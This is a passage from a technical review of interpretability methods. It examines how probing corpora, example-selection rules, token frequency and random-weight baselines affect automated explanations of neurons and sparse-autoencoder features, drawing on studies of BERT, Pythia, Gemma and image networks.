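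Sampling noise accounts for part of the disagreement. A token with 100 occurrences averages 20 per group, and random variation of four or five occurrences is enough to break a real trend. Very common tokens are less affected, which may be one reason they lead the list of trends that hold in all four corpora. The quotation mark has such a trend for 125 neurons, "can" for 120, "is" for 99 and "are" for 98. The paper suggests that BERT represents these widespread words with global directions. If so, an explanation that names a common word will sometimes transfer best to other corpora.

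This test also helps separate the effect of token frequency from other corpus effects. It compares a token's counts across groups of sentences from the same corpus, so the token's overall frequency cancels out, as it does in lift. If a trend holds on Quora but vanishes in the novels, the word being more common on Quora can't explain the difference, except through noise. The sentences around the word must differ in a way that affects the neuron's activation.

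### Would a mixed corpus help?

One response is to choose units likely to behave consistently and search a varied corpus for examples. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output pushes the model towards predicting one token. They argue that such a neuron should have the same role in any text. They took their examples from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. In all 50 cases they tabulated, the strongest examples came from at least two of these sources, and most often from four.

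Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this would be common for ordinary neurons. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one corpus were higher than any from the other. If a researcher merged the two corpora in those cases and kept the top ten, all ten would come from one corpus, and the explanation would be the same as if that corpus had been used alone. A mixed corpus therefore helps only if the selection rule takes examples from different parts of it.

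### SAE features on four corpora

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test on SAE features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. Their corpora were the Pile, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), Wikipedia, and source code from GitHub. Both dictionaries had been trained on the Pile.

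For each corpus, Gemini Flash wrote a new explanation of every feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, or from fewer if there weren't ten. It then scored that explanation on the same corpus. A change in score could therefore come from the new explanation, the new test passages or both. Gemini Flash didn't score the Pile explanations on Wikipedia passages, so the results don't show whether an explanation carries over from one corpus to the other.

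The samples were small, with 10,000 stretches of 32 tokens per corpus. In 320,000 tokens, a token that occurs once per million tokens on average has a 73% chance of not appearing. Only 143 of the 258 Pythia features that were active in the Pile sample had ten activating passages. The comparison uses the roughly 190 features of each model that were active in all four corpora.

The study used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the concept in the explanation. The study's version of simulation may differ from the usual one, because the paper describes predictions for every token but its printed prompt calls for one number per passage.

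#### How consistent the scores were

The average scores give little sign of trouble. On Pythia, average detection stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora. Average simulation was between 0.66 and 0.71 on the three text corpora and fell to 0.57 on code. But an average can stay the same while individual features trade places, so van der Ben and colleagues also calculated the intraclass correlation:

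$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score when the conditions change. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score across conditions, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. By convention, values under 0.5 are considered poor and values above 0.75 good.

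The team calculated the ICC for changes of corpus, draw, explainer and wording. A draw is ten passages taken at random from a feature's 100 strongest on the Pile, and each feature had five draws. The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini. For the wording comparison, Gemini Flash rewrote each explanation three times without changing its meaning. Each cell below gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

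| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Every value for corpus and draw is poor. Simulation and detection scores stay consistent when only the wording changes, so the scorer seems to respond to an explanation's meaning. The values for wording may be slightly too high, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, although simulation and detection stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

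An ICC can also be low because the features have few real differences between them. Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in most conditions, barely better than guessing, so much of the variation between features was probably noise. Detection used ten activating and ten other passages per feature, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is large compared with the standard deviation of about 0.1 across Pythia's features. More test passages would probably raise these ICCs even if the corpora stayed the same.

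#### Where the variance comes from

The team then estimated how much of the variation in scores each choice produced, and also compared three kinds of SAE. The table gives percentages, again with Pythia first.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
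| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Kind of SAE | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These percentages are better read as shares of the variation that the five choices produce than as shares of the total variance, which is what the paper calls them. Each column adds up to about 100%, leaving nothing for differences between features. Under the better reading, the corpus alone accounts for more variation than the kind of SAE on every score for both models. This matters because researchers often use such scores to decide which kind of SAE is best. On Pythia, the largest difference between two kinds was 0.44 standard deviations, on the simulation score, and the same two kinds differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

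The figures for draws need more caution. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Averages over 150 or more features should be nearly equal across independent random draws, and those of two unrelated models shouldn't rise and fall together. Some part of the procedure that both models shared, such as a random seed or the order of the passages, probably shifted all the scores in a draw at once. That would lower the ICC for draws and inflate their share of the variance, making the corpus's share look smaller than it is.

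#### Which features come out on top

A shift that affects every feature equally wouldn't change their ranking, so the team also compared lists of the ten highest-scoring features. They divided the overlap between two lists by the overlap expected by chance and called this ratio "lift", which is unrelated to the lift of a token. For simulation, the ratio between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, no better than chance, so a shared shift alone can't explain the instability between draws.

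For simulation, the ratio of observed to chance overlap between corpora was 0.68 on Pythia. The paper's text gives this figure for the Pile and C4 on both models, as evidence that even two similar corpora disagree, but its results table gives 0.68 as the average over all six pairs of corpora on Pythia, and 0.97 for Apertus. The Pythia result is below chance by only about one shared feature. With about 190 features, chance predicts roughly three shared top-ten places over the six pairs combined, and a ratio of 0.68 corresponds to about two. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 2.63, which includes the ratio of 1 expected by chance.

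Top-ranked features overlapped more across corpora when ranked by detection score than by simulation score. The detection ratios of 4.3 and 9.2 mean that two corpora shared about two of their top ten features on Pythia and about four on Apertus. Anyone who picked features for closer study by simulation score would have got an almost entirely different list from another corpus.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation several times before using it to compare SAEs, and treating an ICC under 0.5 or a ratio under 2 as a warning. They also ask researchers to report the name, size and subject matter of the probing corpus. Without these, a reader can't tell how rare a token could be and still reach the explainer.

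### Specialised features and similar wording

A feature may score differently on two corpora because it behaves differently in them. If it detects medical language, the explanation "diseases and infections" should score higher on text that mentions diseases. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that it isn't the only cause, because they also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which they regard as general web text. But the Pile also contains the code, books and academic writing that Neo and colleagues valued it for, so a specialised feature could well behave differently on C4. Two separate samples of the Pile would make a better comparison, since any disagreement between them would have to be noise.

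The second difficulty is that the explanations changed less than the scores, at least by the paper's measure. Another model turned each explanation into a vector, and the team compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Explanations of the same feature from different corpora averaged 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus, while paraphrases averaged about 0.95. One Pythia feature received nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the explanation barely changed, the test passages must account for most of that range.

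Similarity of 0.8 can nevertheless hide a complete change of meaning. One Apertus feature received these explanations:

- **Pile:** titles, headings and introductory sentences
- **C4:** the end of a phrase
- **Wikipedia:** passive constructions with "by"
- **GitHub:** assembly language source code, particularly comments

Their average similarity was 0.81, almost the same as the 0.84 average for all features. Without knowing how similar the explanations of unrelated features are, we can't take 0.84 as a sign that explanations survived the change of corpus.

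Scores can also stay steady when the explanations are unrelated. Another Apertus feature was explained as headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub, with simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Each explanation predicted the feature's activations fairly well in the corpus it came from, so someone who saw only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt it.

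The paper compares explanations from different corpora using four example features, two from each model. On GitHub, three of the four received an explanation about assembly code, although their explanations on the Pile were about products and services, headings, and titles. The simplest reading is that the GitHub sample contained a lot of assembly code and that these features were active on some of it. Four chosen examples can't establish how common this is, but they are what one would expect if the explanations came from the contents of the corpus.

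The fourth feature's explanations were about bacteria, diseases and infections on the three text corpora, and about computer viruses on GitHub. This change is more informative because the corpora seem to show two parts of one broader meaning. An explainer given both text and GitHub examples might have described the feature better than one given either kind alone.

### A precedent from image networks

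Researchers have also encountered this problem in image networks, where it is easier to check because people have already labelled the objects in the images. Network Dissection, an established method for naming neurons, compares the parts of each image where a neuron is most active with the parts labelled as a given object. It scores each object by dividing the area of overlap by the combined area, then names the neuron after the object with the highest score.

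Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied this to a single scene-recognition network using two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that passed the method's threshold of 0.04 on both, 69 received very different names, according to the full list in the appendix (the main text gives 60). Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal.

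The labels may differ because these neurons respond to several things. To test this, the team checked whether each of the 69 neurons also passed the threshold for its other label, and only seven did. Seven is probably an underestimate, because the two collections use different vocabularies and a neuron can't pass for a label that the images don't have. For example, ADE20k has the label "autobus", and all nine relabelled neurons that Pascal associated with "bus" score exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20k.

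Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the collections differ in content, including how common each object is. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of those in ADE20k. When they explained the network's "corn field" prediction as a weighted list of objects, "dog" was among the top five on Pascal and absent from the top four on ADE20k. The equivalent in text is a common token entering an explanation because it appears so often in the corpus. The collections also differ in how they show a scene, since Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

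They recommend choosing probing data that resembles the network's training data. The explanation then better describes what the unit usually does, but it may still not hold on other kinds of data.

### Resampling a single dataset

When a second collection isn't available, resampling the first can partly show how much a unit's explanation depends on the data. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) do this with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all, and then run the naming method on it. They repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each name comes up.

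On ResNet-50, a common image network, Network Dissection gave a neuron its most frequent name in 79% of runs, on average. CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-and-text model to choose among candidate names, did so in 67%. Network Dissection's average was 91% on a second network but only 28% on a third. On that third network, covering 90% of the runs took an average of seven names per neuron, so reporting a single name would have hidden how uncertain the results were.

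Yan and colleagues then keep the most frequent names until they cover a chosen share of the runs, such as 95%. They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right name, under these assumptions:

- The right name is among the candidates.
- Its true similarity to the neuron exceeds that of every other candidate by at least some fixed margin.
- The images are independent samples from the population of interest.

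The strength of the guarantee depends on the margin, which is unknown in practice and could be almost zero if two of the candidates are near-synonyms. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images. If the original sample happens to favour the wrong name, most of the runs will too.

The paper's formulas do show why rare concepts are harder to identify. For one common measure of similarity, the area under the ROC curve, the possible error with $n$ images and a concept that appears in a share $\rho$ of them is

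$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most 0.012 for a concept in half of the images, but 0.19 for a concept in one image per thousand. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 0.19 is enough to put the wrong name first. The same arithmetic applies to rare words in text.

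Bootstrapping can't show how a unit's explanation would change on another corpus, because all the samples come from the same dataset and common objects remain common in each one. A neuron named "horse" in every resample of Pascal could still be named "pool table" on ADE20k. High agreement across samples shows that the dataset was large enough to produce a stable name. A researcher could apply the same test to text by resampling whole documents.

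### What changes along with the corpus

Changing the corpus changes its topics, its style and its token frequencies together. For a token $t$, write $p_t$ for its frequency, $r_t$ for the probability that the feature passes the threshold on it, and $R$ for the feature's overall rate of activation. By Bayes' rule, the token's share of the activating examples in corpus A, divided by its share in corpus B, is

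$$\frac{P_A(t \mid a>\theta)}{P_B(t \mid a>\theta)} = \frac{p_t^A}{p_t^B} \times \frac{r_t^A}{r_t^B} \times \frac{R^B}{R^A}$$

A new explanation reflects only the product of three factors. The first is the effect of token frequency. The second is the effect of context, since the feature may respond to the same word differently in a novel and in a manual. The third is the same for every token. The experiments with SAE features and image networks don't separate these factors.

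For the geography feature, making "the" ten times rarer cut its share of the activating examples from 74% to 22%. Suppose instead that "the" stays at 5% of the corpus, but the geographical terms appear mostly in tables, with little writing about geography around them. If the feature is then active on 0.5% of the occurrences of "the" rather than 5%, the share also drops to 22%. The explainer would receive the same mix of tokens in both cases, although only the first drop is purely an effect of token frequency.

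A researcher could distinguish these cases using activations that the pipeline already records, by calculating $r_t$ for the same tokens in both corpora. If $r_t$ hardly changes but the explanation does, token frequency is the likely cause. If $r_t$ changes a great deal, the feature depends on context, and no correction for frequency will produce one explanation that fits both corpora. This comparison works best for common tokens, because rare ones occur too few times for a reliable estimate. Common tokens are also the most likely to have displaced the others.

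## Changing which examples the explainer sees

Swapping the corpus changes how common a token is and often how strongly the feature responds to it. Both stay fixed when the explainer sees different passages from the same corpus, because the pipeline has already recorded every activation, so any difference between the explanations comes from the choice of passages.

### Top, random and stratified examples

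Paulo and colleagues made this comparison on more than 500 features from their larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary. They generated explanations from the passages with the highest activations, from activating passages drawn at random, and from equal numbers of passages in each decile of activation. They then scored each explanation on 100 activating passages (ten from each decile) and 100 passages that did not activate the feature.

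The table gives median scores, but features varied widely. Under every rule and on every measure, the middle half of the scores spanned about 0.2. For the embedding score, a small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors. The score is the probability that an activating passage lies closer to the explanation than an inactive one does.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
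|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Deciles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

With 500 features and spreads this wide, each median has a sampling error of about 0.01. The 0.04 gap in fuzzing between top examples and deciles is therefore probably real, while random and decile selection are indistinguishable. Their similarity fits the earlier arithmetic, where both rules gave the same expected mix of tokens. The order reverses on the embedding score, where top examples rank first.

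Explanations written from top examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the activating ones, especially in the lowest activation deciles. Explanations from the other two rules also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. The average scores obscure these differences because balanced accuracy averages the two kinds of error, so large changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel out.

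The test also favours the broader rules because its passages cover all ten deciles, as the random and decile examples do. EleutherAI found the same advantage for random examples in its 2024 experiments on GPT-2, and said that matching the explainer's examples to the test passages should raise scores. Paulo and colleagues note that a test using only strong activations would not reveal the weakness of explanations from top examples.

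When the explainer saw only the top-activating examples for one feature, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the whole activation range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on fuzzing and from 0.74 to 0.93 on detection. The feature seems to respond at least partly to the letters "buff", and the top examples made it look more conceptual than it is.

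For the other feature, top examples produced the better explanation. It was about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Random examples produced an explanation about tokens that come before or after "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Almost any English word appears near a preposition or an article, so this description fits active and inactive text alike. The very common tokens in this explanation came from the words around the active token, so a count of active tokens would not reveal the problem. Paulo and colleagues don't attribute the failure to token frequency, and one feature isn't enough to tell how often such failures happen.

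### How many examples, and how long

Going from 10 examples to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76 and detection from 0.71 to 0.74. With 60 examples, both were 0.01 lower than with 40. More examples give minority tokens a better chance of appearing. A token that supplies 5% of a feature's activating positions has a 60% chance of being absent from 10 random examples, 13% from 40 and 5% from 60. But one or two appearances among 40 may not affect an explanation that has to be short and describe what the examples share.

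Window length made little difference to the fuzzing score, which was 0.75 with 16 tokens, 0.76 with 32 and 0.74 with 64. The detection score was 0.74 at the two shorter lengths and 0.70 at 64. The paper calls the effect of length insignificant, although the drop in detection is as large as the fuzzing gap between top examples and deciles. Leaving the activation strengths out of the prompt lowered each score by only 0.01.

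### Adding inactive passages

The food feature's failed explanation would have been easy to rule out with a few passages in which the feature was inactive, since those contain prepositions and articles too. The same reasoning applies to any common token. Write $r_t$ again for the probability that the feature passes the threshold on token $t$, and $R$ for its overall rate of activation. The token's share of active positions, divided by its share of inactive ones, is

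$$\frac{P(t \mid a>\theta)}{P(t \mid a\le\theta)} = \frac{p_t\,r_t/R}{p_t\,(1-r_t)/(1-R)} = \frac{r_t}{1-r_t}\times\frac{1-R}{R}$$

The frequency $p_t$ cancels, as it does in lift. For the geography feature, the ratio is about 15 for "the" and about 2,600 for each rare term. An explainer can't compute these ratios from a few dozen passages, but it can detect that a word is just as common in the inactive passages as in the active ones.

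Suppose the explainer receives 40 random inactive passages of 32 tokens each, and that tokens occur independently. For the geography feature, about 32 of the 40 passages would contain "the". For the feature in the worked example, which is active on 98% of the occurrences of "the", only one or two would. A modest number of random inactive passages would therefore be enough to distinguish the two features.

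Random passages are much less useful for rarer tokens. In the invented corpus, where "stop" occurs 200 times per million tokens and half of those occurrences don't activate the feature, 40 inactive passages would have only about a 12% chance of including "stop". Random counterexamples used in scoring have the same weakness. A token common enough to crowd out the others is usually common enough to appear in random text, but rarer tokens require a search for near misses.

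EleutherAI tried taking counterexamples from passages that activate features with similar decoder vectors, the directions that features add to the SAE's reconstruction. Such features are sometimes active together, so a supposed counterexample may also activate the original feature. The group hadn't fully accounted for this and kept the results out of its main findings.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) instead looks for inactive sentences that closely resemble the activating ones and uses them to try to falsify an explanation. It also divides each explanation into components, so that one phrase doesn't have to cover a feature with several meanings, and refines the explanation through a tree of revisions. The paper reports that the component format and the tree search improve explanations, and that the similar inactive sentences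 expose biases in existing methods. Because the improvement comes with a new format and search procedure, it doesn't measure how much a common token had distorted the original explanations.

Other methods create new tests for each feature. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language-model agent to propose several explanations of a feature, design experiments to test them, and revise them based on the results. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help construct counterexamples to the claim that a feature detects reasoning. A written counterexample can put a word in a context where it never appears in the corpus.

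The clearest claim that contrastive examples improve labels comes from work on image networks. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that these examples led to more descriptive and discriminating candidate labels for neurons. In a skin lesion classifier, they helped separate clinically meaningful features from confounding visual patterns. The paper leaves text to future work.

Contrasting active and inactive passages rules out whatever the two sets have in common, so the result depends on how the inactive ones were chosen. If they contain "the", that word no longer looks distinctive. If they were chosen for being about geography, the topic no longer looks distinctive, and the explainer may fall back on a word. The score proposed in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) involves the same choice, because it measures whether an explanation distinguishes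 a feature from similar ones. The paper acknowledges that scores will depend on how "similar" is defined, but conjectures, without having tested it, that the ranking of explanations would stay fairly stable.

Such a score would catch a label like "the word 'the'", which fits all of the hundred or so features that Bricken and colleagues found for that word. The collision paper uses 722 features with human-written labels. It predicts that machine-written labels will coincide more often but does not test this.

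### Explanations without corpus passages

Another possible remedy is to give the explainer examples from outside the corpus. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction in Qwen3.6-27B. Sets of eight such texts activated the target SAE feature 89% of the time, and for 30% of features they exceeded the highest activation found in the corpus. However, an explainer given these texts produced worse feature descriptions than one given corpus passages.

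This result is a reason not to assume that removing the corpus will improve explanations, but it doesn't show that token frequency was harmless. The written texts were less varied than corpus passages. They were also written to produce the highest possible activation, so they may be narrow in the same way as top examples. The corpus still influenced them too, because the first stage of training taught the writer to reproduce each SAE feature's top passages.

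*SAEVerbalizer* uses no examples when explaining a feature. It inserts the feature's decoder vector into a language model trained to describe such vectors in words. The paper argues that explanations based on examples describe what the examples share and may miss what the feature represents.

But the training labels came from Neuronpedia, where an explainer had written them from top-activating passages. A filter kept the labels that were specific and consistently supported by the passages, but a label naming an overrepresented token could easily meet both criteria. The best model tested matched Neuronpedia's label for 56% of the 1,000 features in the most strictly filtered general test set. This match rate can't reveal a bias in the Neuronpedia labels, because a model that had learned the bias would match them more often.

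### Passages instead of tokens

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed both what the features encode and what the explainer sees. Their chunk-level SAEs receive the average of a model's activation vectors over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring stretch from the same document, which makes a shared topic more useful than exact wording. Joint-Chunk does both. The team compared these with two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal. All five used the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B and the same billion tokens of the Pile, and each had 65,536 features.

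Averaging should weaken the influence of very common tokens. If "the" makes up about 5% of most passages, it contributes a similar amount to every average, and an SAE's bias terms can account for a constant contribution.

The explainer read 128-token passages, each with a single activation value. The prompt asked for a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and included the instruction "Do not search for a trigger token". To score an explanation, a judge read four active and four inactive passages and picked those that fitted it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages picked and the share of inactive passages rejected, so it is zero if either share is zero. An explanation that named only "the" would score zero if the judge applied it literally, because more than 99% of passages would contain the word.

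#### What changed in the features

The main evidence that the features themselves changed doesn't depend on those explanations. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE, a judge read ten passages that strongly activated it. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a semantic or functional concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for them. By this measure, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK features. The sampling error for each figure is at most about three percentage points, far smaller than the difference between them.

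The team also tested whether features could recognise backtracking, the revision of a plan after an obstacle, in passages without cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's chosen feature detected 66% of these passages, compared with under 5% for either token-level SAE. But the test was harder for the token-level SAEs by design. The instructions for rewriting the passages excluded observed anchor words as well as the usual cues, and the paper describes the whole test as anchored to the token-level baselines. Temporal had the highest detection rate on the original passages across the five kinds of reasoning tested.

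#### What the comparison leaves confounded

All five SAEs used the same explanation prompt, so the study can't isolate the effect of the instruction about trigger tokens. Measuring that effect would require explaining the same features with and without the instruction. The instruction could also make some labels worse, because an explainer that isn't allowed to name a trigger token has no good way to describe a feature that detects a single word.

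The features differ for several reasons. The token-level SAEs learned from a billion vectors, one per token, while the chunk-level SAEs learned from only about five million averages over the same number of tokens. Both kinds could use about 128 features per input, but an input is a single token for the token-level SAEs and a whole passage for the chunk-level ones. Cross-Chunk also has a different prediction task.

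Some of the BatchTopK SAE's apparent dependence on single words came from how Wang and colleagues scored it. When they pooled the same SAE's activations over 128-token chunks and reset its cut-off, the backtracking feature's detection rate on the original passages fell by 31 percentage points. Its rate of correctly rejecting passages with cue words but no backtracking rose by 24 points.

### Varying frequency alone

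Neither these studies nor those that swap corpora reweight or flatten the token frequencies in one corpus and then rewrite the explanations. Makou and colleagues separated tokens into frequency bands, but they were investigating which parts of a model process rare tokens and didn't compare explanations. The studies therefore don't measure how much token frequency affects real explanations, though the sampling arithmetic shows how it could affect them.

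The missing experiment would need no new text. A researcher could run the model once, then draw active positions with weights that depend on how common each token is. With a weight of $p_t^{-\lambda}$, a token's expected share of the examples becomes

$$q_\lambda(t) \propto p_t^{\,1-\lambda}\; r_t$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary random selection, and at $\lambda = 1$ token frequency has no influence. For the geography feature, "the" would supply 74% of the examples at $\lambda = 0$, 16% at 0.25 and 1.2% at 0.5. The model reads the same passages at every $\lambda$, so the activations stay the same and $r_t$ can't change as it does between corpora.

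If the explanation changed from "the" to geographical terms as $\lambda$ rose, the mix of tokens in the examples would be the cause. The researcher would still have to match word length and capitalisation, which vary with frequency, and keep $\lambda$ below 1, where tokens that occur only once would fill many of the places among the examples. The researcher would also need to score every explanation on both ordinary and reweighted test passages. Otherwise, each explanation might score higher merely because its test passages had the same mix of tokens as its examples.

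## Explanations of networks and dictionaries with random weights

Reweighting the examples could show how much an explanation depends on token frequency, but not whether the network had to learn anything to produce the feature. To find that out, researchers compare a trained network with a null model, such as a network of the same design with random weights. Write $L$ for "training produced this feature" and $H$ for "its explanation scores highly". By Bayes' rule, a high score changes the odds of $L$ as follows:

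$$\frac{P(L\mid H)}{P(\text{not }L\mid H)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(H\mid L)}{P(H\mid \text{not }L)}$$

If 90% of learned features and 85% of unlearned ones scored highly, a high score would raise the odds of learning by only 6%.

### Pythia with random weights

Heap and colleagues made this comparison on five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, a running sum that starts with the token's embedding (its vector in the model's input table) and to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at each position, and learned from 100 million tokens. Besides the trained network, they used three random versions:

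- One has Gaussian noise in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- Another has the same noise but keeps the trained input and output tables, so it still contains whatever those tables learned about similar words.
- The last has the weights that Pythia started with before any training.

They also built a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding with fresh Gaussian noise every time a token occurs.

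Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlap across the layers, while the control stays near 0.5. The paper's appendix gives scores for two randomly sampled features per layer. The table shows both scores for layers 0 to 16 of the random network that keeps its trained embeddings.

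| Layer | Trained | Random weights | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.95 | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.83, 0.66 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.48, 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.67 | 0.47, 0.49 |

The scores average 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the random one and 0.51 for the control. The 0.09 gap between the trained and random networks has a standard error of about 0.05, so ten features per network are too few to tell whether there is a modest difference. Both networks score far above the control. The trained network's scores are lower in its last layers (0.70 and 0.80 in layer 24, 0.71 and 0.63 in layer 28).

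The result is weaker for small models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, explanations of random networks scored relatively poorly, and the gap with trained networks narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries have more specific features, which are easier to explain. At 64 features per dimension, the smallest model's dictionary has 32,768 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The largest has 262,144, enough for several per token. But dictionary size can't be the whole explanation. When the team trained a dictionary with only two features per dimension on the one-billion-parameter model, it reconstructed the activations much less well, but its explanations scored about the same.

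### What the control removes

The control falls to chance because a token has a different random vector at each occurrence, so no feature can respond consistently to a word such as "record", to its synonyms or to the topic of the passage. Anything the top examples have in common is a coincidence, so an explanation based on them fails on new passages. These scores also suggest that the scorer wasn't succeeding without the explanation, whereas Chen's counting rule did so on Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs.

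This makes the control a very weak null model. It removes nearly all information about the text, including everything a random network would preserve. Beating the control shows only that the activations carry some information about the tokens. Testing for learning requires comparing trained weights with random ones.

The control is also the nearest thing in these experiments to a pure effect of token frequency. When a feature has no preference for any token, every token has a lift of about 1, and the examples simply follow the corpus:

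$$P(t\mid a>\theta)\approx p_t$$

The explainer should then report whatever is common, and it did. Of the 16 control explanations in the appendix's detailed listing, 15 mention function words, prepositions or articles, compared with only three of the 16 for the trained network. One control explanation reads "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions, that play a functional role in binding phrases". The feature had no access to grammar, though the explanation sounds like a finding about it. Fuzzing exposed the problem here, because incorrect marks fall on function words as often as correct marks do.

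The top examples for features of the random networks show words such as "tasks", "papers", "trainers", "small" and "spectrum", which are far from the most common tokens in English. These features get their labels because each token has a consistent vector, not because common words crowd out rarer ones. The high scores of random networks are therefore little evidence of how often token frequency makes an explanation wrong.

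### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained network to have more complex features, even where the scores were similar. They measured complexity with token entropy, $H=-\sum_v q_v\log q_v$, where $q_v$ is again token $v$'s share of the feature's total activation, here computed only over the examples shown to the explainer. The paper's reported values are probably scaled, because its control features have entropies of about 0.5 although they are active on many different tokens, and an even split between just two tokens would give an unscaled value of 0.69.

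In the trained network, entropy rises with depth. The two sampled features have entropies of 0.01 and 0.05 in layer 0, 0.41 and 0.54 in layer 16, and 0.74 and 0.45 in layer 24. This fits *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which analysed 3.5 million features in five models and found that single-token features were concentrated in layer 0. Entropy stays low in the random network and is high at every depth in the control.

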